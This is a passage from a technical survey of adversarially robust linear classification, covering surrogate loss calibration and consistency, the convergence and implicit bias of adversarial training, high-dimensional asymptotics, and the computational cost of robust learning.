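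Applying the same idea to the 0-1 loss gives a nonconvex objective. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) describes a result by Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2023) for linear classifiers. If the adversary's average perturbation is limited, minimising the worst-case 0-1 loss amounts to minimising a ramp loss plus a penalty on w, where the ramp loss levels off for badly misclassified points.

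### Why no convex loss is calibrated

If the label at x is +1 with probability p and the classifier's score there is s, the expected surrogate loss at x is pφ(s) + (1 − p)φ(−s). Bao and colleagues consider data in the unit ball and linear classifiers with ‖w‖ = 1 and b = 0, for which |s| is the distance from x to the hyperplane. A surrogate is calibrated if, at every x and for every p, any classifier whose expected surrogate loss is close enough to the lowest in the class also has an expected robust 0-1 loss close to the lowest in the class.

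They prove that no convex surrogate is calibrated for this class. The difficulty arises at p = 1/2, when both labels are equally likely at x. A hyperplane more than ε from x is then wrong half the time, whichever side x is on, while an attack can always make a hyperplane within ε of x wrong. The expected robust loss is therefore lower for scores beyond ε in either direction. But the expected surrogate loss is proportional to φ(s) + φ(−s), which is convex and symmetric about zero, so it is smallest at s = 0, where the hyperplane passes through x.

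Using the worst-case loss does not help, because with ‖w‖ = 1 it is φ(s − ε), another convex function of s. For ε = 0.1, the expected losses at p = 1/2 are as follows.

| Score s | Robust 0-1 loss | Worst-case hinge | Worst-case logistic | Shifted ramp, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.10 | 0.744 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.749 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.775 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.864 | 0.75 |

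The hinge loss is the same for the worst score as for the best, and the logistic loss is lower for the worst. Letting ‖w‖ vary does not solve the problem. For a decreasing convex φ, the expected worst-case loss at p = 1/2 is always at least φ(0), and the loss of a hyperplane through x approaches φ(0) as its weights shrink to zero.

### The shifted ramp loss

The last column of the table uses the nonconvex loss that Bao and colleagues propose,

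φ(s) = min(1, max(0, (1 − s + β)/2)),

which falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 and is flat on both sides. The shift β moves it to the right. Without a shift, φ(s) + φ(−s) is the same for every s, so the loss cannot favour scores away from zero. The ramp loss is calibrated when 1 − ε < β < 1 + ε. The sigmoid loss 1/(1 + e^(s − β)), a smooth alternative, is calibrated for every β > 0.

Bao and colleagues illustrate the difference with two balanced Gaussian classes in the plane, centred at (0.3, 0.3) and (−0.3, −0.3), with standard deviation 0.142. They relabel as negative every positive point whose coordinates sum to between 0 and 0.25, about 4% of the positive class. With ε = 0.1, 1.2% of points lie within ε of the best line under the shifted ramp loss, compared with 10.4% under a shifted hinge loss.

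The Gaussian formulas explain these figures. The perpendicular bisector of the segment joining the class means has a boundary mass of 1.1%, a standard error of 2.1% and a robust error of 2.6%. A boundary mass of 10.4% corresponds to a parallel line about 0.22 closer to the positive class. Moving the line there fits the relabelled points better, which lowers the standard error to 1.6%, but it puts many ordinary positive points within the adversary's reach and raises the robust error to about 10.5%.

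In simulations with 500 training points, the ramp and sigmoid losses brought the excess robust error close to zero on both these data and a version with less spread and no relabelling. The hinge loss did so only on the second dataset, and the logistic loss did so on neither.

The evidence from handwritten digits is less clear. Bao and colleagues trained classifiers to tell 0 from each of the other nine digits, with ε = 0.1 and β = 0.5. Averaged over the nine tasks, the robust error was 10.3% for the ramp loss, 11.4% for the hinge, 13.0% for the sigmoid and 28.6% for the logistic loss. But the ramp loss was not calibrated in this experiment, since at ε = 0.1 it is calibrated only for β between 0.9 and 1.1. The sigmoid loss was calibrated, yet it did worse than the hinge on seven of the nine tasks. These results favour the ramp loss, but they do not show that calibration was the reason.

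### What the corrigendum changed

The range for β is narrow because of a correction. The version that Bao and colleagues published in 2020 allowed any β between 0 and 2 for the ramp loss. It compared the expected loss at x with the lowest value attainable at any input, when it should have used the lowest value attainable at x. When ‖w‖ = 1 and b = 0, scores at x cannot exceed ‖x‖, so scores at a point near the origin may be too small to reach the range where a surrogate begins to fall. With β = 0.5, for example, φ(s) + φ(−s) is constant for |s| ≤ 0.5. At a point with ‖x‖ = 0.4 and p = 1/2, the expected ramp loss is therefore the same for every such hyperplane, whether or not it passes through the point. The theorem about convex losses still holds, with a corrected proof.

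The corrigendum also withdrew the claim that calibration implies consistency. A surrogate is consistent for a class if, for every distribution, any sequence of classifiers in the class whose surrogate risk approaches the class minimum also has robust error approaching the class minimum. In *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) gave a counterexample to the withdrawn claim. They also proved that, without assumptions on the distribution, no continuous surrogate is consistent in the adversarial setting.

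Calibration is not enough because a linear classifier must use the same w at every input. Let ε = 0.1, and suppose yx is (0.2, 0) for 60% of the data and (0, 1) for the other 40%. A unit weight vector at 45 degrees to the axes has margins of 0.14 and 0.71, so its robust error is zero. The ramp loss with β = 1 is calibrated, but minimising it on these data maximises the average margin, which turns w to 73 degrees. The first group's margin falls to 0.06, so the robust error is 60%, but the average margin rises because the second group's margin grows by more than the first group's shrinks.

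Part of this difficulty arises even without an adversary. Le and colleagues cite a 2012 result by Ben-David and colleagues that the linear classifier that minimises a convex surrogate loss can have an error close to one even when another linear classifier has an error close to zero.

Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, measures the conflict between inputs by the minimizability gap. This is the lowest average surrogate loss that a single classifier can reach, minus the average of the lowest losses reachable at each input separately. In the example it is about 0.05. Zhong proves a bound for linear classifiers trained on the worst-case version of the ρ-margin loss, a ramp that falls from 1 at zero to 0 at ρ. If ρ is no larger than the largest offset that the class allows, then

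excess robust error ≤ excess surrogate risk + minimizability gap.

Awasthi and colleagues had already shown that this loss is consistent when the gap is zero. A steep ramp can make the gap zero. In the example with ρ = 0.05, a unit weight vector at 30 degrees has margins of 0.17 and 0.5 on the two groups. Its worst-case loss is zero on both, so every minimiser is robust. However, a steeper ramp is flat over more of its range, which can leave gradient descent with a zero gradient on more examples.

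For worst-case convex losses, by contrast, Zhong shows that a bound on excess robust error that depends only on excess surrogate risk and holds for every distribution can never be smaller than 1/2. The same is true of the worst-case sigmoid loss when the class includes w = 0. This is compatible with the result of Bao and colleagues. If ‖w‖ is fixed at 1, the worst case shifts the sigmoid by ε, which makes it calibrated, but if the weights can shrink towards zero, the shift ε‖w‖ shrinks towards zero too.

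### When convex losses work for linear classifiers

The argument against convex losses relies on inputs where the two labels are almost equally likely. The Massart condition rules these out by requiring |2p − 1| ≥ ξ at almost every x, for some ξ > 0. Bao and colleagues prove in the corrigendum that, under this condition, the hinge loss with any shift β ≥ 0 is calibrated for linear classifiers. When p > 1/2, the expected loss keeps falling until the score reaches 1 + β. No score in this class exceeds 1 + β, so the largest available score minimizes the loss.

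The logistic loss requires a stronger condition, ξ > tanh(ε/2), because its expected value is lowest at s = ln(p/(1 − p)), and this score must exceed ε in magnitude. At ε = 0.1, p must lie outside the interval from 0.475 to 0.525.

Zhong quantifies calibration under the Massart condition. For the worst-case hinge loss, if the class allows offsets of at least 1, the excess robust error is at most (1 + ξ)/(2ξ) times the sum of the excess surrogate risk and the minimizability gap. The factor is 3 for ξ = 0.2 and 1 for noiseless labels. The gap still matters even when labels are noiseless, as they are in the two examples where training failed, with w = 0 and with w at 73 degrees.

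Convex losses can find the robust optimum for Gaussian classes, even though these classes violate the Massart condition because p passes continuously through 1/2 between them. Dobriban and colleagues consider the Gaussian class model with Σ = I. If b = 0, the worst-case surrogate risk is the average of φ(w·μ − ε‖w‖ + ‖w‖z) over a standard normal z. For any fixed ‖w‖ and any strictly decreasing φ, this risk is smallest when w points along μ, which is also the direction that minimises the robust error.

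Their theorem extends this to classifiers with an offset if φ is convex or the classes are balanced, but the proof needs both conditions. With unequal classes and no adversary, for instance, logistic regression has the offset ln(π/(1 − π)) rather than the theorem's zero offset.

The result for the logistic loss is stronger, because worst-case training with unlimited data finds the best robust classifier for Gaussian classes with any class balance and any covariance matrix, as long as ε < ‖μ‖. An earlier section showed that this classifier is the Bayes rule after the adversary shifts each class by the vector z that brings them closest together. For every w and b, the worst-case logistic risk is at least the ordinary logistic risk on those shifted classes. The ordinary risk is lowest at the true log-odds, which are linear, with weights w = 2Σ⁻¹(μ − z) and offset −q. For these weights the shift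 z is also the worst attack, so the two risks are equal and the same weights and offset minimize the worst-case risk.

The second dataset in the simulations of Bao and colleagues consisted of two balanced, round Gaussian classes. They rescaled the parameters to length 1 after every training step, but the minimiser of the logistic risk still points along μ. The failure of the logistic loss on that dataset must therefore come from the finite sample or the optimisation.

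The hinge loss lacks this property. In the earlier example with ‖μ‖ = 1, Σ = I, 20% of the data positive and ε = 0.5, the best hyperplane has a robust error of 18.6%, and minimizing the worst-case logistic loss finds it. The worst-case hinge loss is lowest at w = 0 and b = −1, which gives a classifier that always outputs −1 and has a robust error of 20%.

### When the learner may use any function

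The theory is more complete for the class of all measurable functions. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) gives a criterion from Frank's earlier work with Niles-Weed. A continuous, decreasing loss φ that tends to zero is consistent on every distribution exactly when (φ(s) + φ(−s))/2 < φ(0) for some s. The ρ-margin loss and the shifted sigmoid meet this criterion, but no convex loss can.

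In the standard counterexample, both classes are spread uniformly over the same ball of radius ε. Any constant classifier has a robust error of 1/2, which is optimal. A function that equals 1/n everywhere except at the centre, where it equals −1/n, has a robust error of 100%, because the adversary can move every positive point to the centre and the negative points are already misclassified. But its scores approach zero as n grows, so its worst-case surrogate risk approaches φ(0), the lowest value a convex loss can reach here.

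Such distributions are unusual. Frank's earlier work shows that when the data have a density, a convex loss φ such as the hinge or logistic is consistent for their distribution exactly when the best robust classifier is unique up to degeneracy. This means that relabelling any part of the region where any two optimal classifiers disagree gives another optimal classifier. Equivalently, under some optimal attack, the two classes are equally likely only on a set of probability zero. In the counterexample, "always +1" and "always −1" are both optimal, but a classifier that switches label halfway across the ball is not.

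Gaussian classes with ε < ‖μ‖ meet the condition, because after the optimal shift the classes are equally likely only on a hyperplane. The hinge loss is therefore consistent over all functions in the example where it failed over linear ones. A step function that equals 1 on one side of the best hyperplane and −1 on the other has a worst-case hinge risk of 0.37, twice its robust error, while the constant classifier has a risk of 0.40. A linear score cannot make this jump, so minimizing the hinge loss over linear functions does not find the best robust classifier, even though that classifier is linear.

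Frank's 2025 paper adds bounds on the excess robust error in terms of the excess surrogate risk. The bound is linear if the loss is consistent for every distribution. It is also linear, under mild conditions on the loss, if the optimally attacked data satisfy a Massart-type condition. A third bound, which depends on the distribution, covers every case in which the loss is consistent, including convex losses on Gaussian data. It is not known whether these bounds are the best possible.

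### Choosing a loss

The robust error of a linear classifier is easy to measure, so the surrogate loss only has to produce good candidates. A learner can train classifiers with several losses, penalties and radii, count the held-out examples on which each has a margin of at most ε, and keep the classifier with the lowest count.

Comparing candidates by their surrogate loss is much less reliable. Le and colleagues prove, for unrestricted score functions, that the only losses that always rank classifiers by robust error are positive multiples of the 0-1 loss, plus a constant for each label. For example, a classifier with a worst-case functional margin of 0.001 at every point has no robust errors and an average logistic loss of 0.693. Another with margins of −0.001 at 99% of points and 10 at the rest has a robust error of 99% but a lower loss, 0.687. Le and colleagues also found pairs of trained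 image networks in which the network with the lower cross-entropy, the usual training loss, had the higher classification error under their attacks.

The worst-case logistic loss is a sensible first choice because it is convex, exact for Gaussian classes and reliable when some hyperplane is robust on nearly all the data. Weights close to zero, or a classifier that always predicts the more common class, may mean that the surrogate has failed, although a constant classifier can be the right answer when the radius is large. If many labels near the boundary are wrong, or a few examples lie far on the wrong side, it is worth trying a shifted ramp loss, starting from the logistic solution. In the one-dimensional example where minimizing the convex losses gave w = 0, minimizing the ramp loss with β = 1 and ‖w‖ = 1 gives the correct answer, w = 1. But the ramp objective may have several local minima,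 so the held-out count should be used to check whether the result is an improvement.

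## What adversarial training converges to

The worst-case logistic loss rarely has a closed-form minimiser, so learners usually reduce it with gradient descent. If some hyperplane separates the training set with a margin above ε, the loss has no minimiser, because it keeps falling as w grows longer. The resulting classifier then depends on the path the algorithm takes as well as on the loss.

### The update for a linear model

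Each step moves every training example a distance ε against its label along w, then takes an ordinary gradient step on the moved examples. Let b = 0, let sᵢ = yᵢ(w·xᵢ) − ε‖w‖ be the worst-case functional margin of example i, and let η now be the step size. For the logistic loss, the update is

w ← w + (η/n) Σ pᵢ(yᵢxᵢ − εw/‖w‖), where pᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(sᵢ)).

The weight pᵢ is close to 1 for examples that the attack pushes far onto the wrong side and close to 0 for those that stay far on the correct side. The moved examples depend on w, but the algorithm treats them as fixed when it computes the gradient. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the worst perturbation is unique, because the gradient of the worst-case loss then equals the gradient of the loss with that perturbation held fixed. At w = 0 no perturbation changes the loss, so the first step uses the original examples.

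For example, take a positive point (1, 2) and a negative point (−1, 1), so that yx is (1, 2) and (1, −1). The max-margin direction is (1, 0), with margin γ = 1 on both points. Let ε = 0.5 and η = 1, and start from w = 0.

1. Both weights are 1/2, so w becomes half the average of yx, which is (0.5, 0.25). This direction is 26.6 degrees from (1, 0), and the margins are 1.79 and 0.45. The negative point is not yet robust.
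2. The attack lowers both functional margins by ε‖w‖ = 0.28, to 0.72 and −0.03. The weights are now 0.33 and 0.51, so the negative point counts for more. The new w is (0.73, 0.23), at 17.5 degrees, and the smaller margin rises to 0.65.

Without the attack, the second step would give (0.85, 0.30), which is 19.4 degrees from (1, 0) and has a smaller margin of 0.61. Both versions are moving toward (1, 0), and the adversarial one is slightly closer.

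### How many steps a given margin takes

Charles and colleagues prove that on separable data with ε < γ, the worst-case logistic loss after t steps is about (ln t)²/t. By the earlier bound on robust training error, every training example has margin at least ε once the loss is below (ln 2)/n. For data in the unit ball, this takes on the order of (n/(η(γ − ε)²))^q steps for any q > 1. The step size η must also shrink in proportion to γ − ε when the gap is small, so the number of steps grows as ε approaches γ, but only polynomially in 1/(γ − ε).

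From a bad starting point, ordinary gradient descent can take exponentially longer than adversarial training to reach a given margin. Suppose there is one example, x = (1, 0) with label +1, and training starts at w = (0, c). Ordinary gradient descent never changes the second coordinate, and the first grows only like ln t, so reaching margin ε takes about exp(cε/√(1 − ε²)) steps of size 1. For c = 10 and ε = 0.9, that is about 900 million steps. Adversarial training takes 13, because the term −εw/‖w‖ shrinks the useless second coordinate. Ordinary gradient descent needs only one step if it starts from w = 0. Charles and colleagues give a lower bound of exp(c/(1 − ε)) steps for ordinary gradient descent from (0, c), which is too high. With c = 1 and ε = 0.5, their bound is about 7.4, but two steps are enough.

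Their experiments show the same pattern on less artificial data. On two groups of points in the plane and on two species from the Iris flower dataset, adversarial training quickly reached a margin of ε and then improved it slowly.

Adversarial training can be much slower in a more naive variant, where the learner keeps every adversarial example it has generated and retrains in each round with any method that finds a separating hyperplane. Charles and colleagues prove that this can take exponentially many rounds in d, even with only two training points, γv labelled +1 and −γv labelled −1, where v is a unit vector. Suppose the learner's first hyperplane has a unit weight vector w₁ and a small margin s. The adversary adds the point γv − εw₁ with label +1. A later unit vector w with the same margin classifies this point correctly as long as w·w₁ < s/ε. In high dimensions, exponentially many unit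 vectors can have pairwise dot products this small, so a worst-case learner can go through them one at a time without increasing its margin.

This is a worst case over retraining methods. A support vector machine without slack would return the max-margin hyperplane in the first round.

### Convergence in direction

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that ordinary gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the max-margin direction, but its error in direction after T steps shrinks only as 1/log T. Li, Fang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent Based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* that adversarial training with an l2 radius below γ converges to the same direction, and that its error can be about 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors.

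The faster rate requires choosing ε according to T so that γ − ε shrinks roughly like 1/√T. The paper sets this gap to order √(log T/T), but its bound on the length of w requires a gap larger by a factor of about √(log T). The larger gap does not change the final rate. With a fixed radius, the rate remains logarithmic, as Salehi and Hassibi (2020) show in *Robustifying Binary Classification to Adversarial Perturbation*.

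To see why, split w into a part of length a along the max-margin direction and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part stays bounded, so the angle between w and the max-margin direction shrinks like 1/a. In ordinary training, the examples nearest the hyperplane have a loss of about e^(−γa). As a grows, the gradient vanishes and growth almost stops. The adversary changes the exponent to −(γ − ε)a, so the gradient lasts longer. Unless ε is extremely close to γ,

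a ≈ ln(1 + (γ − ε)²ηT)/(γ − ε).

For fixed ε, this is still logarithmic in T, with a larger constant. But when γ − ε is of order 1/√(ηT), a is of order √(ηT).

In the two-point example, the perpendicular part settles at about 0.23. The angles below are approximate and are for the exponential loss e^(−s), which Li and colleagues analyse, with infinitely small steps and ηT = 10,000.

| Training radius ε | Angle to the max-margin direction |
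|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4° |
| 0.5 | 0.8° |
| 0.9 | 0.3° |
| 0.98 | 0.2° |
| 0.999 | 0.8° |

Training without an adversary would need ηT of about 10³⁴ to reach the angle in the fourth row. In the last row, w grows slowly again because ε is so close to γ that the pull towards the origin almost cancels the push outwards.

The speed-up has limited practical use because it requires knowing γ quite precisely, and a support vector machine finds the same hyperplane directly. It also isn't specific to adversarial training. An earlier version of the paper, *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019), notes that normalised gradient descent, which rescales the gradient so that it doesn't vanish, achieves a similar rate.

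For l2 attacks on separable data, adversarial training with ε < γ converges to the same classifier as ordinary training. The limit changes if the perturbations are measured in another norm or if the examples have different radii εᵢ. For different radii, Salehi and Hassibi show that gradient descent converges to the direction of the shortest w satisfying yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 + εᵢ‖w‖ for every i, which keeps examples with larger radii further from the hyperplane. For deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices together, *Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* proves that the product of the matrices also converges to the max-margin direction.

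### When the radius exceeds the margin

If ε > γ, no hyperplane is robust on every example, and the worst-case loss has a finite minimiser. Li and colleagues prove that this minimiser also minimises the ordinary loss plus a penalty λ‖w‖, for some λ that depends on ε.

At a nonzero minimiser the gradient is zero, so the weighted average of yᵢxᵢ, with weights proportional to pᵢ, equals εw/‖w‖. In the two-point example, every weighted average has first coordinate 1, so the cosine of the angle between w and (1, 0) is 1/ε. The angle is 18 degrees at ε = 1.05 and 25 degrees at ε = 1.1. The minimiser reaches w = 0 at ε = 1.12, the length of the unweighted average (1, 0.5), and stays there for larger ε.

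On any training set whose average of yx is longer than γ, the minimiser shrinks to zero as the training radius ε rises from γ to the length of that average. Its direction moves from the max-margin direction to the direction of the average. A larger ε therefore replaces a classifier that depends only on the examples closest to the decision boundary with one that weights all examples equally. With a limited sample, the average may be the better classifier.

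### Guarantees with noisy labels

Let OPT be the lowest robust error of any halfspace through the origin. *Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise* (Zou, Frei and Gu, 2021) bounds the robust error of adversarial training in terms of OPT, without assuming anything about how the labels arise. For l2 perturbations, the bound is of order √OPT, up to logarithmic factors, when training uses the logistic loss, and of order OPT when it uses a nonconvex sigmoidal loss. If OPT is 1%, the first bound is a multiple of 10% and the second is a multiple of 1%.

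The analysis assumes that in every two-dimensional projection of the input x, the density is at most some constant everywhere and at least some positive constant near the origin. Isotropic log-concave distributions satisfy both conditions, with constants that do not depend on d. The upper bound on the density limits the boundary mass of every hyperplane to order ε. The lower bound implies that every hyperplane through the origin has boundary mass of at least order ε, so OPT cannot be much smaller than ε.

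For the logistic loss, the proof compares the trained classifier with the best robust halfspace. Let v be the unit weight vector of that halfspace, and scale it to ρv, which has length ρ. The worst-case loss φ of ρv comes from three groups of points.

- Points that v gets wrong under attack have probability OPT and an average loss of order 1 + ρ.
- Points within ε + s of the hyperplane have probability of order ε + s. Those that v classifies robustly have a loss of at most φ(0).
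- All other points have a loss of at most φ(ρs).

Setting ρ = ln(1/OPT)/s makes the last contribution about OPT. The total is then of order OPT·ln(1/OPT)/s + s + ε. With s = √OPT, the first two terms are both about √OPT, and ε is at most of order OPT. Gradient descent finds weights whose worst-case loss is nearly as low as that of ρv. The robust error is at most the worst-case loss divided by φ(0).

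The difficulty is the factor ρ in the first group, which reflects how heavily a convex loss counts badly mislabelled points. If every point lies at least γ₀ from v's decision boundary, including the points v mislabels, the second group disappears for ε below γ₀. Under this condition, Zou and colleagues obtain a robust error of order OPT/(γ₀ − ε), up to logarithmic factors, even with the logistic loss.

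The theorem for the logistic loss also requires all data to lie in the unit ball. In high dimensions this conflicts with density bounds that are independent of d, because data in the unit ball have an average variance of at most 1/d per coordinate. The argument about the population loss can be repaired for isotropic log-concave data, because their tails are light enough that mislabelled points far from the hyperplane add only another logarithmic factor.

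The sigmoidal loss in the second theorem is e^(−m/ε) for a worst-case margin m > 0 and 2 − e^(m/ε) otherwise. It is almost flat beyond a few multiples of ε, so distant mislabelled points have little influence. At each step, the algorithm updates w using a new example and then rescales w to length 1. The proof tracks the distance between w and the best robust weight vector w*. It replaces each label with the one w* would give and treats the points where the two labels differ as a small correction. As long as the angle between w and w* is larger than a multiple of ε, the expected step brings w closer to w*. Once the angle is of order ε, the fraction of points on which w and w* disagree is also of order ε. The robust error is then of order OPT, because OPT is at least of order ε.

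This theorem assumes isotropic inputs and a standard error for w* of at most order ε. Together, these make OPT proportional to ε, so the theorem covers only problems with little label noise relative to the radius. The hidden constants may also be large, because the conditions in the proof include factors such as 100 and 2¹⁴. Both theorems guarantee only that some classifier along the training path is good, so the learner still has to choose one using held-out data. Since √OPT is only an upper bound, the comparison does not prove that the logistic loss does worse on any particular problem.

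### When d and n grow together

An exact asymptotic formula can show whether a larger training radius would help for a specific model of the data, which bounds with unspecified constants can't. It gives the limit of the trained classifier's error as n and d tend to infinity with n/d fixed. This limit is not random, even though the classifier is, because the error depends on the weights w only through a few numbers. In the Gaussian class model, these are w·μ, ‖w‖ and wᵀΣw. The theory replaces an optimisation over d weights with a small set of equations for these numbers.

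Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2020), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, do this for Gaussian classes with any covariance matrix and perturbations in any l_p norm. They assume that ‖μ‖ stays comparable to the noise in any one direction and that ε is a fixed fraction of the length of μ. One of their results is a sharp threshold for n/d. Below it, some hyperplane almost certainly has a margin above ε on every training example. Above it, almost certainly none does. For l2 perturbations, Σ = I and b = 0, the threshold is equivalent to the largest value over angles θ of

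sin²θ / E[max(0, g + ε − ‖μ‖cos θ)²],

where g is a standard normal variable and θ is the angle between w and μ. For ‖μ‖ = 2, this gives:

| ε | Threshold for n/d |
|---|---|
| 0 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 2.1 |
| 1.5 | 0.9 |

When d = 1,000, for example, a linear classifier can separate up to about 6,000 examples with a margin above 0.5, even though the classes overlap and the best possible robust error at radius 0.5 is 6.7%.

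Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi find that adversarial training against l2 attacks doesn't affect standard accuracy below the threshold, as the convergence results imply, but improves it above the threshold. Training against l∞ attacks reduces standard accuracy below the threshold. Above it, standard accuracy first rises and then falls as the training radius grows.

The l2 improvement comes from the shift towards the average of yx, which makes a smaller angle with μ than the max-margin classifier does. At n/d = 6 and ‖μ‖ = 2, the angle between the max-margin classifier and μ is about 36 degrees, the same as the maximising angle in the formula. The angle between the average of yx and μ is about 12 degrees.

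| Classifier | Standard error | Robust error at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Max-margin, for training radii below 0.5 | 5.4% | 13% |
| Average of yx, approached at a training radius of 2.04 | 2.5% | 7.2% |
| Best possible | 2.3% | 6.7% |

The max-margin classifier is the most robust on the training set, but on new data its robust error here is almost twice that of the averaging classifier. Training with a radius well above the test adversary's 0.5 would therefore help. This conclusion assumes Σ = I, for which averaging estimates the best direction.

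Donhauser and colleagues argue that fitting every training example can hurt robustness even when the labels contain no noise. A ridge penalty helped in their l∞ experiment, which is consistent with this argument.

### Robust and non-robust directions

*A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) studies data drawn from a single Gaussian and labelled by a linear rule w*, with or without label noise. Earlier exact results for this kind of model include those of Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2023), which Tanner and colleagues describe as covering l2 attacks and comparing adversarial training with the lowest attainable error. Tanner and colleagues also let the adversary's and defender's budgets vary by direction. Eight equations determine the errors, and their predictions agreed well with simulations at d = 1,000.

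If all directions have the same variance, and the training and test budgets are also uniform, adversarial training has almost no effect given enough data. Tanner and colleagues prove that it changes both standard and robust error by at most order d/n. This is because all hyperplanes through the origin have the same boundary mass in this case, and ordinary training also aligns w with w*.

Unequal variances create a trade-off. Suppose x₁ has standard deviation 1, x₂ has standard deviation 0.1, and the correct label is the sign of x₁ + 10x₂, so both features are equally informative. An l2 adversary with ε = 0.1 can easily reverse the sign of x₂, but rarely the sign of x₁.

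| Weights w | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 10), the true rule | 0 | 52% |
| (1, 1) | 22% | 28% |
| (1, 0) | 25% | 29% |

Here x₁ is a robust feature, and x₂ is a useful but non-robust one. The lowest robust error comes from giving x₂ much less weight than the true rule does, at a large cost in standard error. (The ordinary robust error also counts perturbations that change the correct label.)

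In the version with two blocks of features, Tanner and colleagues prove that shifting the training budget towards the less robust block raises the standard error and lowers the boundary error. This shift lowers the robust error whenever the test radius is small enough. A uniform budget, which is ordinary l2 adversarial training, also performed well in their calculations because it already affects the low-variance features most.

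The effect of adversarial training also depends on the directions in which the adversary is strongest. If most of its power is in directions that are orthogonal to w* on average, training with a large enough radius reduces the boundary error to zero, and the robust error falls to the standard error. The classifier learns to ignore directions that don't affect the label. If the attack is strongest along w*, the robust error is lowest at one particular training radius, which the learner has to find by validation.

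A ridge penalty does not fully replace adversarial training in this model. Even when Tanner and colleagues chose the ridge coefficient that minimised the standard error, the result still depended on the training radius. For l2 attacks of small radius, they approximate the adversarial objective by the ordinary loss plus two penalties, one proportional to ‖w‖ and the other to ‖w‖².

Vilucchio and colleagues recommend the dual of the attack norm as the penalty, as Awasthi and colleagues do, but for a different reason. The dual norm of w limits the part of w that consistent attacks exploit. But shrinking w without changing its direction shrinks the scores by the same factor and leaves every attack equally effective. The penalty therefore helps only if it improves the direction of w.

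### The course of training

The formulas above describe the end of training, while Sabelli describes its whole course for stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once and takes a number of steps proportional to d. As d grows, the worst-case loss after each step concentrates around the solution of a system of differential equations. The theory covers classification and regression. It assumes a nonzero starting point and two Gaussian classes with means of bounded length and covariance matrices that may differ but must have the same eigenvectors. In simulations of logistic regression on two such classes, the loss curves from individual runs moved closer to the prediction as d increased.

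Sabelli's more detailed conclusions concern only least-squares regression with a single Gaussian class:

- In ordinary least squares without noise, a small enough constant step size brings w steadily closer to the minimiser. With an l2 adversary, no constant step size guarantees this.
- Up to constant factors that do not depend on d, the worst-case loss evolves as it would in ordinary least squares with a step size and a ridge penalty that both change during training.
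- When training converges, the limit is the solution of a ridge regression. The final value of the changing penalty is its ridge coefficient, which satisfies a fixed-point equation.
- The step size that reduces the loss most in the next step can differ from the one that brings w closest to the minimiser. Unequal variances are one of the two main causes.

By the third result, adversarial regression converges to a simple limit, even though its path is complicated. With the logistic loss on separable data, w instead grows without bound and only its direction converges.

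## The computing time of robust learning

With enough examples, the hyperplane with the fewest training margins at or below ε is nearly the best one for the population. The time needed to find it depends mainly on how the labels arise. Polynomial-time algorithms, whose running time grows at most like a fixed power of the problem size, exist if some hyperplane is robust on every example or if noise flips every label with the same probability. For arbitrary labels, the exact problem is intractable under standard assumptions.

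Unless stated otherwise, the data lie in the unit ball and b = 0. Many results compare a learner facing an adversary of radius ε with the best hyperplane at a margin γ slightly larger than ε.

### When some hyperplane is robust on every example

In the realizable setting, the learner needs a weight vector w with y(w·z) > 0 for every training example (x, y) and every z within ε of x. For each z this condition is linear in w, so the solutions form a convex set. *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* finds a solution with the ellipsoid method, which keeps an ellipsoid that contains solutions and tests its centre. If the centre fails, the method needs a hyperplane through or beside the centre with all the solutions on one side. It then encloses the part of the ellipsoid on that side in a smaller ellipsoid and repeats.

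The attack supplies that hyperplane. If w is not robust at (x, y), the worst perturbed point z has y(w·z) ≤ 0, whereas every solution w′ has y(w′·z) > 0. In the previous section's two-point example, yx was (1, 2) and (1, −1), and ε was 0.5. The candidate w = (0, 1) fails on the second point, where the worst perturbation turns yx into (1, −1.5). Every solution must therefore satisfy w₁ > 1.5w₂, which rules out (0, 1) and every other candidate on its side of the line w₁ = 1.5w₂.

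The ellipsoid method takes on the order of d²b rounds, where b is the number of bits needed to write down the data and a solution. The adversarial perceptron of Bhattacharjee and colleagues is simpler, but its upper bound of ((1 + ε)/(γ − ε))² updates grows rapidly as ε approaches the best margin γ. If γ = 0.2 and ε is smaller by one millionth, the bound exceeds a trillion updates. With a gap this small, the ellipsoid method mainly needs to work with more digits.

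The method also handles other perturbation sets, as long as the learner can efficiently find a hyperplane separating the set's convex hull from any point outside the hull. The set itself, such as the rotations of an image, need not be convex. A halfspace that classifies two perturbations of an example correctly is also correct on the segment between them, so the learner can replace the set with its hull. The hyperplane requirement is close to the weakest possible, because any efficient way to compute the robust loss of every halfspace, offsets included, also gives an approximate way to find such hyperplanes.

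In the realizable setting, robust learning is easy for linear classifiers but can be intractable for slightly more complex ones. The paper cites a 2019 result by Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan on classifiers that output the sign of a quadratic polynomial. When some classifier in this class fits the data, ordinary learning is easy, but robust learning under l∞ perturbations is intractable.

### Noise that flips labels at a fixed rate

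Suppose that some w* of length 1 has |w*·x| > γ at every point, and that noise flips each label with probability η < 1/2. No classifier can have a robust error below η. Minimizing the hinge loss can fail here, because correctly labelled points far from the hyperplane contribute no gradient, while flipped ones still move w in the wrong direction.

The remedy in *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* is a convex loss that keeps a gentle slope on the correct side. In its simplest form, the learner minimises the average of φ(y(w·x)) over ‖w‖ ≤ 1, where

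φ(s) = (1 − η)(1 − s/γ) for s ≤ γ, and φ(s) = η(1 − s/γ) for s > γ.

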